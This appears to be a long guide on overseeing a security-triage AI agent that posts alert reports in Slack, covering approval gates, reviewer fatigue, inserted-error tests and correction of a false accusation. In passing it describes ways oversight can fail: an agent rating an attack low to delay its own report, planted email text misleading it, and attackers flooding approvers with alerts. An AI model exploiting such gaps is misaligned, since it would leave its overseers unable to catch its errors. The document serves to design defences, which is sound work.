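None of these gates applies before the agent posts its findings in the thread, for good reasons. Someone would have to read about 47 drafts a day, and that person would often be the one who was going to read the reply anyway. A reply in a thread mostly reaches people who are already looking at that alert. TRM also expects engineers to ignore any tool that makes them leave Slack, so with a separate review console, the reports might go unread.

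Other companies also let agents post findings without approval but leave decisions about repairs to people. Elastic reasons that a weak recommendation wastes an engineer's time, while a weak repair changes a live system. Its sample workflow writes the agent's analysis into the case record before requesting approval for the repair. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes code-security tools that post their findings directly beside proposed code changes, while people decide what to patch.

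The weakness of this arrangement is that people approve actions based on agent reports that nobody has checked. Suppose TRM's agent proposes deleting an access key, and its risk report leaves out a server that still uses the key. The agent can't delete the key until someone clicks Proceed, but that person may approve the deletion because the report doesn't mention the server.

The closed alerts are also a problem, because a real attack among the 238 might go unnoticed for weeks. Jessurun and Franklin call automatic closing the lightest form of autonomy, and an engineer can reopen a closed alert in seconds, but only if she knows something is wrong with it. The 17% measures how much work the agent saved, not how often it was right.

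TRM's agent closes about eight alerts a day, so a person spending two minutes on each could review them all in about 16 minutes. The review could happen the next morning, so it wouldn't delay any post. TRM's direct posting of escalations is easier to defend, because a person will look at the evidence for each one.

### Slack's guidance and the "always allow" button

Slack, whose software TRM builds on, recommends a stricter starting point. Its guide for agent developers, *Governance and trust*, calls for approval gates before an agent "creates, sends, or deletes anything", which, taken literally, covers every reply TRM's agent posts. But Slack also asks developers to reduce the burden on users and not to add process for its own sake, and the guide describes a way to relax the gates over time. At first, the agent asks for confirmation whenever it uses a new capability. The user can choose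 "Always allow", "Allow once" or "Deny", and the agent stops asking about any class of action the user always allows.

An "Always allow" option works well when an agent acts for one person, who bears the consequences of her own choice. In an incident channel, a responder who clicks it at 03:00 to silence her phone also lets the agent post future reports to her colleagues without approval. Responders should therefore see only "Allow once" and "Deny". A team lead can grant standing permission, with an expiry date, for one kind of report after a shadow trial of that kind.

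Before removing an approval gate, Elastic suggests checking several measures, including how often reviewers accept, edit, or decline proposals and how long each request waits for an answer. The edits are especially useful because they show what the agent gets wrong. A high acceptance rate is weaker evidence, since tired reviewers may approve proposals without reading them.

Slack wants users to be able to tell an agent from a person at all times, and advises developers to log which channels the agent accessed, what it did, who triggered it and which model it used. An approval step makes it slightly harder to keep agent and person distinct. If a responder approves the agent's draft, the post should still appear under the agent's name, with a line such as "approved by" and the responder's name. Readers will then know that a person read the report but didn't do the investigation.

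### Reports that leave the company

AI laboratories that search for flaws in other organisations' software generally promise that a human will check each finding before they report it. Google's bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, finds and reproduces each flaw by itself, but an expert reviews its findings before Google reports them, a company spokesperson said in August 2025 (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review every disclosure that starts with an automated system. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding it reports. Recipients have good reason to want these checks. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products until the end of the year because of a surge in automated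 submissions, most of them invalid, as TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reported. But human review limits how many reports can go out. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, according to the company's public dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported, 3,225 went directly to the software's maintainers without the same independent check.

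A team has similar reasons to require approval for posts in a channel it shares with customers or suppliers, who can't open the logs and will treat the post as the company's position. The comparison is weaker for urgent warnings inside the company, because a responder may have only minutes, while the maintainer of a software library can usually wait a few days for a report.

### A draft at 02:10

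In another invented example, the team lowered its rule about unfamiliar countries to low severity after Marta's first trip. A month later, her account signs in from Lisbon at 02:03, and the agent finishes a draft at 02:10. If nothing else happens, the agent's verdict is "expected behaviour". If the account also starts forwarding mail to an outside address and exports the payroll file, this triggers a high-severity rule. The agent's verdict is then "malicious", and it recommends ending the account's sessions.

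| Time | Low severity, "expected behaviour" | High severity, "malicious" |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | The agent submits its draft to the posting service. | The agent submits its draft to the posting service. |
| 02:10:15 | The draft passes the automatic checks. The service sends the on-call responder a private message that doesn't sound an alarm. | The draft passes the automatic checks. The service pages the on-call responder and posts one line in the alert's thread: "Serious report awaiting review." |
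| 02:20:15 | Nobody has answered. The service keeps the draft private and leaves the alert open. | Nobody has answered. The service posts a shortened warning marked "unreviewed" and pages the backup responder. |
| 02:27 | | The backup responder opens the searches and phones Marta, who has exported nothing. |
| 02:33 | | He ends the account's sessions and replaces the label with his name and the time. |
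| 08:00 | The agent repeats its searches, and an analyst receives the updated draft. | |
| 08:05 | The analyst finds the trip in Marta's calendar and approves the report. | |

In the low-severity case, the six-hour delay does almost no harm. The alert stays open, and the on-call responder can sleep. The agent repeats its searches in the morning because the account might have done something suspicious at 04:00. Otherwise, the analyst would be approving a draft whose evidence didn't cover the whole night.

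The ten-minute wait in the high-severity case needs more justification, since the earlier example favoured posting plain warnings immediately. But this draft names an employee and recommends an action, so the team has a reason to have someone read it first. Waiting also does much less harm here because the responder is paged at 02:10 and can start investigating as soon as she wakes up.

At 02:20, the service shortens the warning by leaving out Marta's name and the recommendation. It might then read, "Unreviewed: a payroll account signed in from a new country, began forwarding mail outside the company and exported a file." The service builds this from the draft's separate fields, so the agent doesn't have to write new text that would need checking. The recommendation stays with the draft, where the backup responder can read it beside the evidence.

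Severity determines which of the two paths a draft takes, so an agent that rates an attack "low" could delay its own report until morning. The service should use the higher of the agent's rating and the detection rule's rating. If the agent tries to dismiss an alert that the rule rates as severe, the service should hold the dismissal and page someone.

### The default when nobody answers

The most important setting in an approval step is what the service does when the approver doesn't respond. A ten-minute veto window and a ten-minute approval step can send the same message to the same approver. If nobody replies in time, the service posts the draft under a veto window, which amounts to direct posting with a short delay. Under an approval step it holds the draft, so nothing is posted while people are asleep.

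If the on-call responder answers 90% of requests within ten minutes during the day and 30% at night, the default for unanswered requests applies to 10% of reports by day and 70% at night. It also applies more often in a serious incident, when the approver is busy with something else. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the attacking agents took full control of their first machine at 19:53 on a Saturday. If a security agent had drafted a warning then and a posting service had held it until 08:00 on Monday, the warning would have arrived 36 hours late.

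A team may not have chosen how long its approval requests wait. In Elastic's software, the step that waits for a person has no time limit of its own, so an unanswered request can wait forever. The sample workflow has a 30-minute limit, but it covers the entire run, so if the agent spends 12 minutes investigating, the approver has 18 minutes left.

Elastic advises "don't convert silence into approval" and says expired requests should end without any action. That rule is right for clearing a cache, because nothing changes if nobody approves. But holding back a warning can do harm, since responders may not know that an attack is under way. The service can still post the warning without breaking Elastic's rule, as long as it marks the post "unreviewed" and records that nobody answered. That way, silence never counts as a person's agreement or authorises a change to a system.

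The right default therefore depends on the kind of draft.

| Kind of draft | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Hold it and leave the alert open | A wrong dismissal can end an investigation |
| Warning | Post it as "unreviewed" and page a second person | Responders may not know about the attack |
| Recommended action | Hold the recommendation and post only the warning | Someone may follow bad advice |
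| Line of context | Post it as "unreviewed", or discard it after an hour | It does little harm but soon goes out of date |
| Post that outsiders will read | Hold it and page a second person | The company can't easily take it back |

An attacker could exploit any of these defaults by setting off dozens of harmless alerts to keep the approver busy. The false warnings fill the channel if the service posts unanswered reports, and they delay any real warning if it holds them. The service can reduce the problem by combining requests about the same account and putting severe ones at the top of the approver's list.

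The team should also test the default, because a wrong setting may go unnoticed until the first night nobody answers. The team can stage a harmless attack at 02:00, have the on-call responder ignore her phone, and check what appears in the channel and who gets paged next.

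## Keeping human review effective

An approval step protects the channel only while the approver checks the drafts. Many approvers start out careful but end up approving drafts without checking them, and the posting service records the same approval either way.

### How approval becomes a formality

If an approver spends five minutes checking each draft and 5% of drafts are wrong, she works for an average of 100 minutes per error. If the agent improves until only 1% are wrong, that average rises to more than eight hours. After weeks of finding nothing, she will probably check less, although the remaining errors can do just as much harm.

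Volume makes this worse because people examine alerts in less detail once they have looked at too many in a day, according to Jackie Bow, who leads the team behind CLUE at Anthropic. A fluent draft is also much easier to accept than to check. "Expected behaviour, business travel" sounds like something a colleague has already worked out, and a reviewer can approve it with one click. To check it, the reviewer has to open several searches and perhaps phone Marta at two in the morning.

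Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue". Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They may read plans more closely because plans are rarer and more interesting, though people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different one.

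To test attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less reason to be careful than an on-call responder, because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a human approver may add very little after an automatic check. The software let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only 6 of those.

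A catch rate that low would also reverse the result of the earlier cost comparison, which assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of errors. At 13.6%, weekday review would cost $65 per report and save $13.60.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people discount information that contradicts that output.

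The most relevant experiment comes from Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups and asked each analyst to judge 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, another saw the emails in the agent's order without knowing where the order came from, and a control group worked without the agent. The analysts earned more for fast, accurate work.

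The agent had judged all the real emails correctly, so Bono created errors by swapping verdicts. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 received the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst's queue contained one wrong "not malicious" verdict and one wrong "malicious" verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Misjudged by analysts who saw it | Misjudged by the control group |
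|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |

The differences for "malicious" verdicts are small enough to be chance. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also spent about 50% longer on malicious emails, so Bono concludes that they didn't accept warnings without checking them. But they missed far more attacks when the agent called an email harmless. The order of the emails may explain some of that gap, because these analysts saw the emails it had dismissed last, while the control group saw all emails in random order.

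The agent's verdict also prevented many false alarms. Bono told the analysts to expect 95% of "not malicious" verdicts to be correct. At that accuracy, 100 such verdicts would include five real attacks. Analysts who see the verdicts would miss about 2.3 of those attacks and raise 13 false alarms, while analysts who don't would miss 0.9 and raise 33. Hiding the verdicts would therefore catch one or two more attacks but raise 20 more false alarms.

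The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment from another field that helps explain the bias. In it, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, and they corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. An approval form that takes only a click to approve but asks for a written reason to reject creates the same problem.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and many of the stronger results came from online workers with no stake in the answer. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying Anthropic's 13.6% figure to a security team. The concern applies less to Bono's results, which come from professionals doing a familiar task for performance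 pay.

### What security practitioners trust and fear

Practitioners already worry about this. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and specialists who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models. In interviews averaging 79 minutes, participants listed possible uses, ranked them by impact and feasibility, sketched an ideal workflow and argued against their own design. They then rated five risks the researchers had chosen.

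They mostly trusted models to write reports and summarise news about threats. Most rejected using them to detect attacks and analyse incidents, because general-purpose models lacked information about the organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft. Some had gone further. One company with more than 150,000 employees was already using a model on "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

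These practitioners trust models to write but not to investigate, and a security agent's report involves both. The model writes well, but good writing is little evidence of a good investigation. One engineer warned that a model can argue persuasively even when it's wrong.

Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could let a real attack through. A few participants admitted they didn't always verify a model's output. They blamed time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and growing familiarity with the tool, and some said people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. One manager said people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip it "again and again" until the model is making the decisions.

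The study recorded participants' opinions and did not measure error rates. Most participants were from Western Europe, and people interested in language models were probably more likely to volunteer. The interviews began in January 2025, so some complaints about weak models are out of date. The concern about over-reliance is less likely to become outdated, since people have more reason to stop checking a model's work as it improves.

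### How much a team can review

An agent with TRM Labs' alert volume would write about 1,400 reports a month. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 117 hours, or roughly 70% of one person's working time.

Five minutes may also be optimistic. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that drafts reports for analysts at a university's security operations centre. The three analysts who used it most had median times of 7.6 to 20.6 minutes from starting the agent to closing a ticket. This includes the agent's investigation and any interruptions, so the review itself took less. But if each review took 15 minutes, 1,400 reports would take 350 hours, more than two full-time jobs.

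Suppose 140 of the reports recommend an action, 70 give a high-severity verdict, and 40 do both. A team that reviews only the reports that do at least one of these has 170 to read.

| What people review | Reports a month | Minutes each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, quickly | 1,400 | 5 | 117 |
| Recommended actions and high severity, quickly | 170 | 5 | 14 |
| The same reports, checked against the logs | 170 | 15 | 43 |
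| The same, plus 100 other posts after publication | 270 | 15 | 68 |

The last option takes little more than half the time of reading everything quickly, and it gives reviewers three times as long for each report they read. They also get fewer requests, which should help them stay attentive. But 1,230 reports a month go out unread, and about six of those will be wrong if the error rate is one in 200.

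People who use agents heavily already review their work selectively. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets Claude write code without approving each step but reads every code review Claude drafts before other teams see it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data showing that experienced users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often when something looks odd. Interrupting works less well for posts because people in the channel read them immediately.

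### Asking for the reviewer's verdict first

A reviewer can't simply adopt the agent's verdict if she has to commit to her own before seeing it. The posting service can show her the alert and the raw search results, and have her choose "harmless", "malicious" or "can't tell". It then shows her the agent's draft and sends any disagreement to a second person.

Bono's control group gives the best estimate of the benefit of having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the agent's verdict. Analysts in that group never saw the verdict and caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly dismissed, compared with 54% for analysts who saw it. But because the control group didn't see the verdict afterwards either, the 83% doesn't include cases where a reviewer sees it after making her own judgment and changes her mind.

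*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often experts abandon correct judgments after seeing AI advice. Pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (7% of all assessments) replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Recording an estimate first didn't prevent every harmful switch, and the study can't show how much it helped because every expert did it.

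This method is slow and produces extra false alarms, so a team should keep it for drafts where a mistake could hide an attack, such as one that dismisses a high-severity alert. Bono instead recommends that analysts not review the agent's "not malicious" verdicts at all, because analysts mostly agree with them. That saves a lot of time if the agent misses few attacks, but the team still needs another way to find the attacks the agent does miss.

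### What a low override rate means

The override rate is the share of drafts that reviewers change or reject. A 2% rate could mean that 2% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches them all, or that 20% are wrong and the reviewer catches a tenth of them.

Elastic counts its agent's verdict as correct if it matches the reason the analyst gives for closing the case. By this measure, accuracy rose from 60% to 92% after the agents received more context. When accuracy was 60%, analysts had stopped reading the agent's summaries, so their decisions were fairly independent of it. Now a Slack button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" fills in the closing notes and closes the case in one click. If analysts pressed it every time without reading, the measured accuracy would rise to 100%.

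Careless approvals can also affect later verdicts. Elastic's agents read how analysts closed cases from the same detection rule over the past 30 days and are instructed to treat those decisions as the truth. If an analyst accepts a wrong dismissal, the agent may use it as a precedent.

Whether reviewers make an agent's verdicts more or less serious is more informative than how often they change them. Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's drafts with what six analysts filed on 108 tickets. The analysts kept at least some of the draft's text in 91% of tickets but accepted the verdict in only 67% and the recommendation in 69%, so they weren't approving everything. Yet the published counts imply that they made the verdict less serious in 34 tickets and more serious in only 2, and accepted all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. Those 38 may all have been right, but nobody independently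 checked them. The analysts in Bono's study also tended to agree with the agent when it called something harmless.

In 26 tickets, the analysts deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain. They often had good reason, since many of the uncertain verdicts concerned a type of network tunnel that students commonly set up. But a reader of the final report can't tell whether the analyst resolved the doubt or just deleted the statement. The posting service should keep the agent's list of gaps and prompt reviewers for a short explanation, such as "students run these tunnels", when they mark a gap as resolved.

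A team should record overrides by reviewer, report type and direction, along with how long each review took and whether the reviewer opened any evidence. If a reviewer approves a report with five findings in eight seconds, she can't have checked it.

### Inserting known errors

A team can measure a reviewer's attention by occasionally giving her a draft that it knows is wrong. Bono's method is easy to adapt for this. The team takes an alert from a past attack, replaces the correct verdict with a dismissal, and uses the explanation from a similar harmless case. Other drafts could name the wrong account or leave out a failed search.

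Suppose reviewers catch 10 of 20 inserted errors and correctly reject 28 of 1,400 real drafts. If they also catch half of the real errors, the agent made about 56 errors, and 28 of them reached the channel. If they had caught 19 of the 20 inserted errors, the same 28 rejections would mean that only one or two real errors got through.

If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 inserted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, so the team should combine several months of results before it judges anyone. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every inserted error, so the team must also count how many correct drafts she rejects.

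The service has to block a test draft from the channel even if the reviewer approves it, and tell her straight away that it was a test. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. The team should suspend tests during a serious incident, when a false draft could divert someone from a real attack. It also shouldn't punish reviewers for failing a test, because frightened reviewers will reject good drafts to protect themselves.

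Both Bono and Anthropic inserted errors to measure reviewers' attention. Regularly inserting errors might also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find, but neither experiment examined that.

### Sampling after publication and rotating reviewers

Approval can catch errors only in reports that someone reviews, so the team also needs to check a random sample of posts afterwards. Most of the sample should be dismissals, because models can close many alerts about real attacks, as they did in Canale's simulation.

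If one post in 200 is wrong, a monthly sample of 100 has a 39% chance of containing at least one error, and six months of samples have a 95% chance. The person who checks a post shouldn't be the one who approved it, and she should reach her own verdict before checking it, as in a shadow trial.

The evidence for rotating reviewers is indirect. In one study, Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which supports short turns, such as 20 drafts per reviewer. But nobody in the study handed over to a fresh colleague. Rotation could also lead to missed errors, because a reviewer who knows the agent's usual mistakes may catch more of them. A team can keep some of that knowledge by giving each new reviewer a list of recent errors.

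Rotation shouldn't leave responsibility unclear. According to the research review in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), people accept wrong automated output more readily when they have little individual accountability. This is another reason to put the approver's name on each post.

Teams can also make an agent's work easier to check by having it attach screenshots of the pages it consulted. The university analysts studied by Banstola and colleagues barely used their agent until it did this. Its share of tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four, although other improvements also contributed. A screenshot proves that a lookup happened, but not that it was relevant. In one case, the agent looked up a malware sample that the alert mentioned only as background and reported it as if it were on the user's computer.

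### When to widen or withdraw permission

A team should give an agent permission to post directly for one kind of report at a time, such as warnings from a particular detection rule. According to *Articles by Maggie Musquez*, Elastic's team analysed accuracy at each confidence level before letting AI close 12% of cases on its own. At TRM Labs, Jessurun and Franklin require each new workflow to have a published performance target and meet it before it counts as finished.

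After the shadow trial, there should be a period of normal approval in which reviewers catch most of the errors deliberately inserted into the agent's posts, say 80%. If they catch fewer, their approvals are poor evidence that the agent is accurate. The agent's harmful error rate should also be low enough that the burden of review outweighs its benefit. Permission to post without review should expire after a few months unless someone renews it.

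Withdrawal should be quicker, and any on-call responder should be able to order it.

| Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or its access to logs changes | Require approval for all reports and run a new shadow trial |
| Two harmful errors in a sample of 100 posts | Require approval for that kind of report |
| The agent dismisses a real attack | Hold dismissals from that detection rule and recheck the past month's |
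| A report leaves out a search that the agent knew had failed | Require approval until the team finds the cause |
| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the inserted errors | Give them fewer drafts and stop widening permission |

The limit of two errors is a compromise between withdrawing permission needlessly and missing a rise in the error rate. If the true error rate is an acceptable 0.5%, a sample of 100 will contain two or more errors about 9% of the time, and the team will withdraw permission needlessly. If the rate has risen to 3%, the team will withdraw permission about 80% of the time. With a limit of one error, the team would withdraw permission from the acceptable agent in 39% of samples.

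A vendor may replace the model without the team noticing, so the response to a model change needs to be automatic. The posting service can record the model's version with every draft and require approval as soon as the version changes. The usual defaults for unanswered drafts still apply during the new trial.

### Keeping analysts' own skills

Reviewers learned to recognise a bad investigation by doing investigations themselves, and an agent takes away much of that practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" argument that the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes Bainbridge's related concern that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of people who used to do the work by hand, and that later operators would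 lack those skills.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had AI help gave up more easily and did worse on their own. Studies linking heavy AI use to poorer critical thinking are weaker evidence because, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* points out, they often survey people only once and so can't show that anyone's skill declined. None of this work followed security analysts for years.

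The evidence from security teams is mixed. One of the university analysts told Banstola and colleagues, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," but also said the tool left more time to examine each ticket in depth. An analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues feared a generation that couldn't work without language models, while a security chief in the same study was using one to train new staff faster.

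*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, recommends restoring the practice that automation has displaced. A security team can do this with its monthly sample of the agent's posts. If five analysts split 100 posts and investigate each alert from scratch before opening the agent's report, each does 20 unaided investigations a month. At 15 minutes per investigation, that takes each analyst five hours, which are already included in the 68 hours in the earlier table.

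New analysts need this practice most and should do it before they approve anything. Banstola and colleagues' agent was available only to analysts whom managers considered experienced, all with at least six months in the job, to reduce the risk that they would miss its mistakes. The team should also switch the agent off for an occasional shift to find out who can still trace a login by hand, before an outage or a model's refusal makes that necessary during an attack.

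## Correcting a wrong report and assigning responsibility

Any agent that posts often enough will eventually post something false, even if a person reviews its drafts. Readers may act on a false report within minutes, so the team should decide beforehand how to correct one and who will do it.

### Correcting a false accusation

In an invented example, the agent posts an unreviewed report at 16:40 on a Thursday in a channel with 14 members: "Marta exported the payroll file and sent it to a private address. Verdict: malicious. Recommended action: suspend her account." In fact, a scheduled job under Marta's account sends the file to the company's pension provider every month. The provider has just moved to a new web domain, and the agent mistakes the unfamiliar address for a private one.

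At 17:25, a payroll colleague recognises the provider's name in the address. By then, the on-call responder has suspended Marta's account and a manager has phoned human resources. Ticketing software has copied the report into the case record, and a second agent has put the accusation in a daily summary for 60 people.

| Time | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 17:25 | The responder marks the original post "Disputed. Do not act on this report" and leaves its text in place. |
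| 17:40 | The pension provider confirms its new address by phone. The responder changes the label to "Incorrect" and posts a correction in the same thread. |
| 17:45 | She asks everyone who received the report what they did because of it. She restores Marta's account and restarts the export job, and the manager phones human resources again. |
| 18:00 | An engineer searches tickets, summaries and other agents' saved notes for copies of the claim and corrects each one. |
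| 18:15 | The responder sets the posting service to require approval for any report that accuses someone of taking data. |
| 18:20 | The engineer locks the full record of the investigation and limits who can open it. |

If a second person is free at 17:25, she should suspend similar posts immediately, because the agent could repeat the mistake while the responder is on the phone.

The label is "disputed" at first because the correction could be wrong too. An attacker might have registered a domain that resembles the pension provider's and fooled the colleague with it. Withdrawing a warning amounts to a dismissal, so somebody should confirm the correction through a source the attacker can't control, such as a phone number on an old invoice. If the false report was a dismissal, the responder should reopen the alert and page whoever she needs before correcting the post, because the attack may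 still be under way.

Deleting the post would be quicker, but it would remove the evidence of what people saw, and those who had already read it might never learn that it was wrong. If a post exposes a password, the service should hide the password and keep the original text in the restricted record. Once the correction is up, the team can hide Marta's name in the same way, so that someone who searches for her later doesn't find the accusation.

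The responder should state plainly what was false and what happened: "The 16:40 report was wrong. Marta did not take payroll data. A scheduled job sent the file to our pension provider, as it does every month. If you passed the report on or changed anything because of it, reply here." A phrase such as "no further action needed" would leave Marta under suspicion. Replies in a thread may notify only the people who took part in it, so the responder should also send the correction to the whole channel and to the 60 people who received the summary.

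Some people will forget what they did or be embarrassed to admit it, so the team should also check the change logs for Marta's account and the payroll system from 16:40 onward. It shouldn't reverse every change automatically. For example, if an engineer replaced a weak password they found while investigating, the new password should stay.

The call to human resources is harder to undo. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. It tells teams to verify that an incident has occurred before they estimate its severity, and to notify human resources when malicious insider activity has occurred. Nobody had established that there was an incident or that Marta had acted maliciously. The guidance also warns that incident records can identify users who may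 have behaved inappropriately, and says that only authorised people should have access to them. Even if the accusation had been true, it should not have been posted in a channel with 14 members.

Human resources should correct any note it made. Marta's manager should tell her the same day what the report said, who received it and what the team has done about it. Otherwise she may hear about it from a colleague first. She may also know of a recipient the team has missed.

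The correction needs to reach other agents as well as people. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, describes agents that accept another agent's invented output as true. The agent that wrote the daily summary could have saved the claim about Marta and might repeat it next month. Searching for the report's number will find exact copies, but a summary may leave the number out, so the engineer should also search for Marta's name and the file name. The ticket's closing reason must be "false positive", because some agents, such as Elastic's, learn from how analysts closed earlier cases.

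The team should suspend a broad group of posts at first and narrow it once it knows the cause. It should also recheck the past month's reports for other addresses that the agent called private.

### Tracing the cause

Any of several failures could have produced the false sentence about Marta. The team can identify the cause only if software saved the right records at the time.

| Cause | How it could have produced the report | Record that would show it |
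|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The agent couldn't open the list of suppliers. | Every search, the period it covered, and whether it returned results, found nothing or failed |
| Misread evidence | The agent found the new address in the list but read the wrong line. | The raw results, saved with the finding that cites them |
| Planted text | An outsider's email called the file "Marta's private copy". | Where each piece of text came from and who could have written it |
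| Failed check | The check that rejects unsupported claims had crashed, and the service posted anyway. | Each check's version, settings, input and result |
| Careless approval | An approver clicked after eight seconds. | What she saw and opened, how long she took and how many drafts were waiting |

The posting service should save the model's version and the agent's instructions and settings with every report. Companies rarely publish these details after an incident. The firm Manifold Security examined 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The companies may know more than they disclosed, but a customer shouldn't count on getting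 the details from a vendor later.

Running the agent again cannot replace these records because, as ASD warns, an agent may act differently even when the prompt looks identical. Repeated runs on the saved evidence can still help. If the agent accuses Marta in nine runs out of ten but stops when the team adds an up-to-date supplier list, the cause is probably missing data. If it accuses her in only one run out of ten, the team needs a check that catches occasional errors.

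When several agents share a task and their logs are scattered, it can be hard to tell which agent made a mistake. The team can avoid this by attaching the report's number to every search, check, approval and chat message. ASD also recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, which would show whether the security agent or the summary agent wrote a particular sentence.

A wrong report often has more than one cause. The agent misread the address because nobody had updated the supplier list, no check required evidence for the word "private", and the team's settings allowed the agent to post an accusation before anyone had read it. Updating the list would prevent this mistake but not the next one involving an unfamiliar address. The NIST guidance therefore asks teams to look for underlying or systemic causes.

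Many engineering teams investigate mistakes in a blameless review. They ask what each person knew at the time and why a decision seemed reasonable, and they don't use the answers to discipline anyone. This makes people more willing to explain things that the logs don't show. For example, a log might record an eight-second approval, but not that a manager had just told the approver to clear her queue.

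Nelson and colleagues describe similar "lessons learned" meetings, with input from everyone involved in an incident. They add that teams should often share lessons as soon as they find them, without waiting for recovery to finish. Marta's team could warn colleagues about the new pension address that evening and hold its review the following week.

"Careless approval" usually needs further explanation. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites the aviation investigator Jerome Lederer, who argued that "pilot error" doesn't explain why an accident happened. He wanted investigators to separate errors caused by the aircraft's design, ignorance, deliberate bad practice, the environment, and psychological or social pressures. Similarly, an approval form might hide a failed search, or an approver might not know about the monthly export or might have 40 drafts waiting. She is careless only if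 she could reasonably have checked and chose not to.

### Who answers for the report

Even after a blameless review, somebody has to explain the error to the people it harmed, repair the damage and change the system. Business leaders disagree about who that should be. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports on a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 of them. About a quarter held the employee using the AI responsible for a serious mistake, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About 10% blamed the vendor and about 10% were unsure. A company that hasn't decided this beforehand can expect the same disagreement during an incident.

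The team that runs the agent chose its instructions, data and checks, so the team is responsible for faults in them and can't pass that responsibility to a supplier. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)*, Jerry Caviston, chief executive of Archive360, argues that a vendor may share responsibility for a defect, but a company that gives an agent access to its systems must answer for how it uses the agent.

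The vendor is responsible for defects in its product and for changes it makes without warning. Nelson and colleagues say that when an outside provider takes on part of incident response, the contract should clearly divide the responsibilities, and the response team should know who is responsible for what. For a purchased agent, the contract should also say how much notice the vendor gives before changing the model and how quickly it hands over logs after an error.

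The manager who let the agent post directly is responsible for the evidence behind that decision, such as a shadow trial that included accusations against employees. If nobody had tested the agent's accusations, the manager had already made a mistake by letting it post them, before it mentioned Marta.

The person who invokes an agent is responsible for what they ask it to do and where they tell it to post. At Meta, the engineer had asked only for an analysis, so publishing it wasn't the engineer's decision. If an alert starts the agent, whoever turned on automatic investigations for that detection rule is responsible for that choice.

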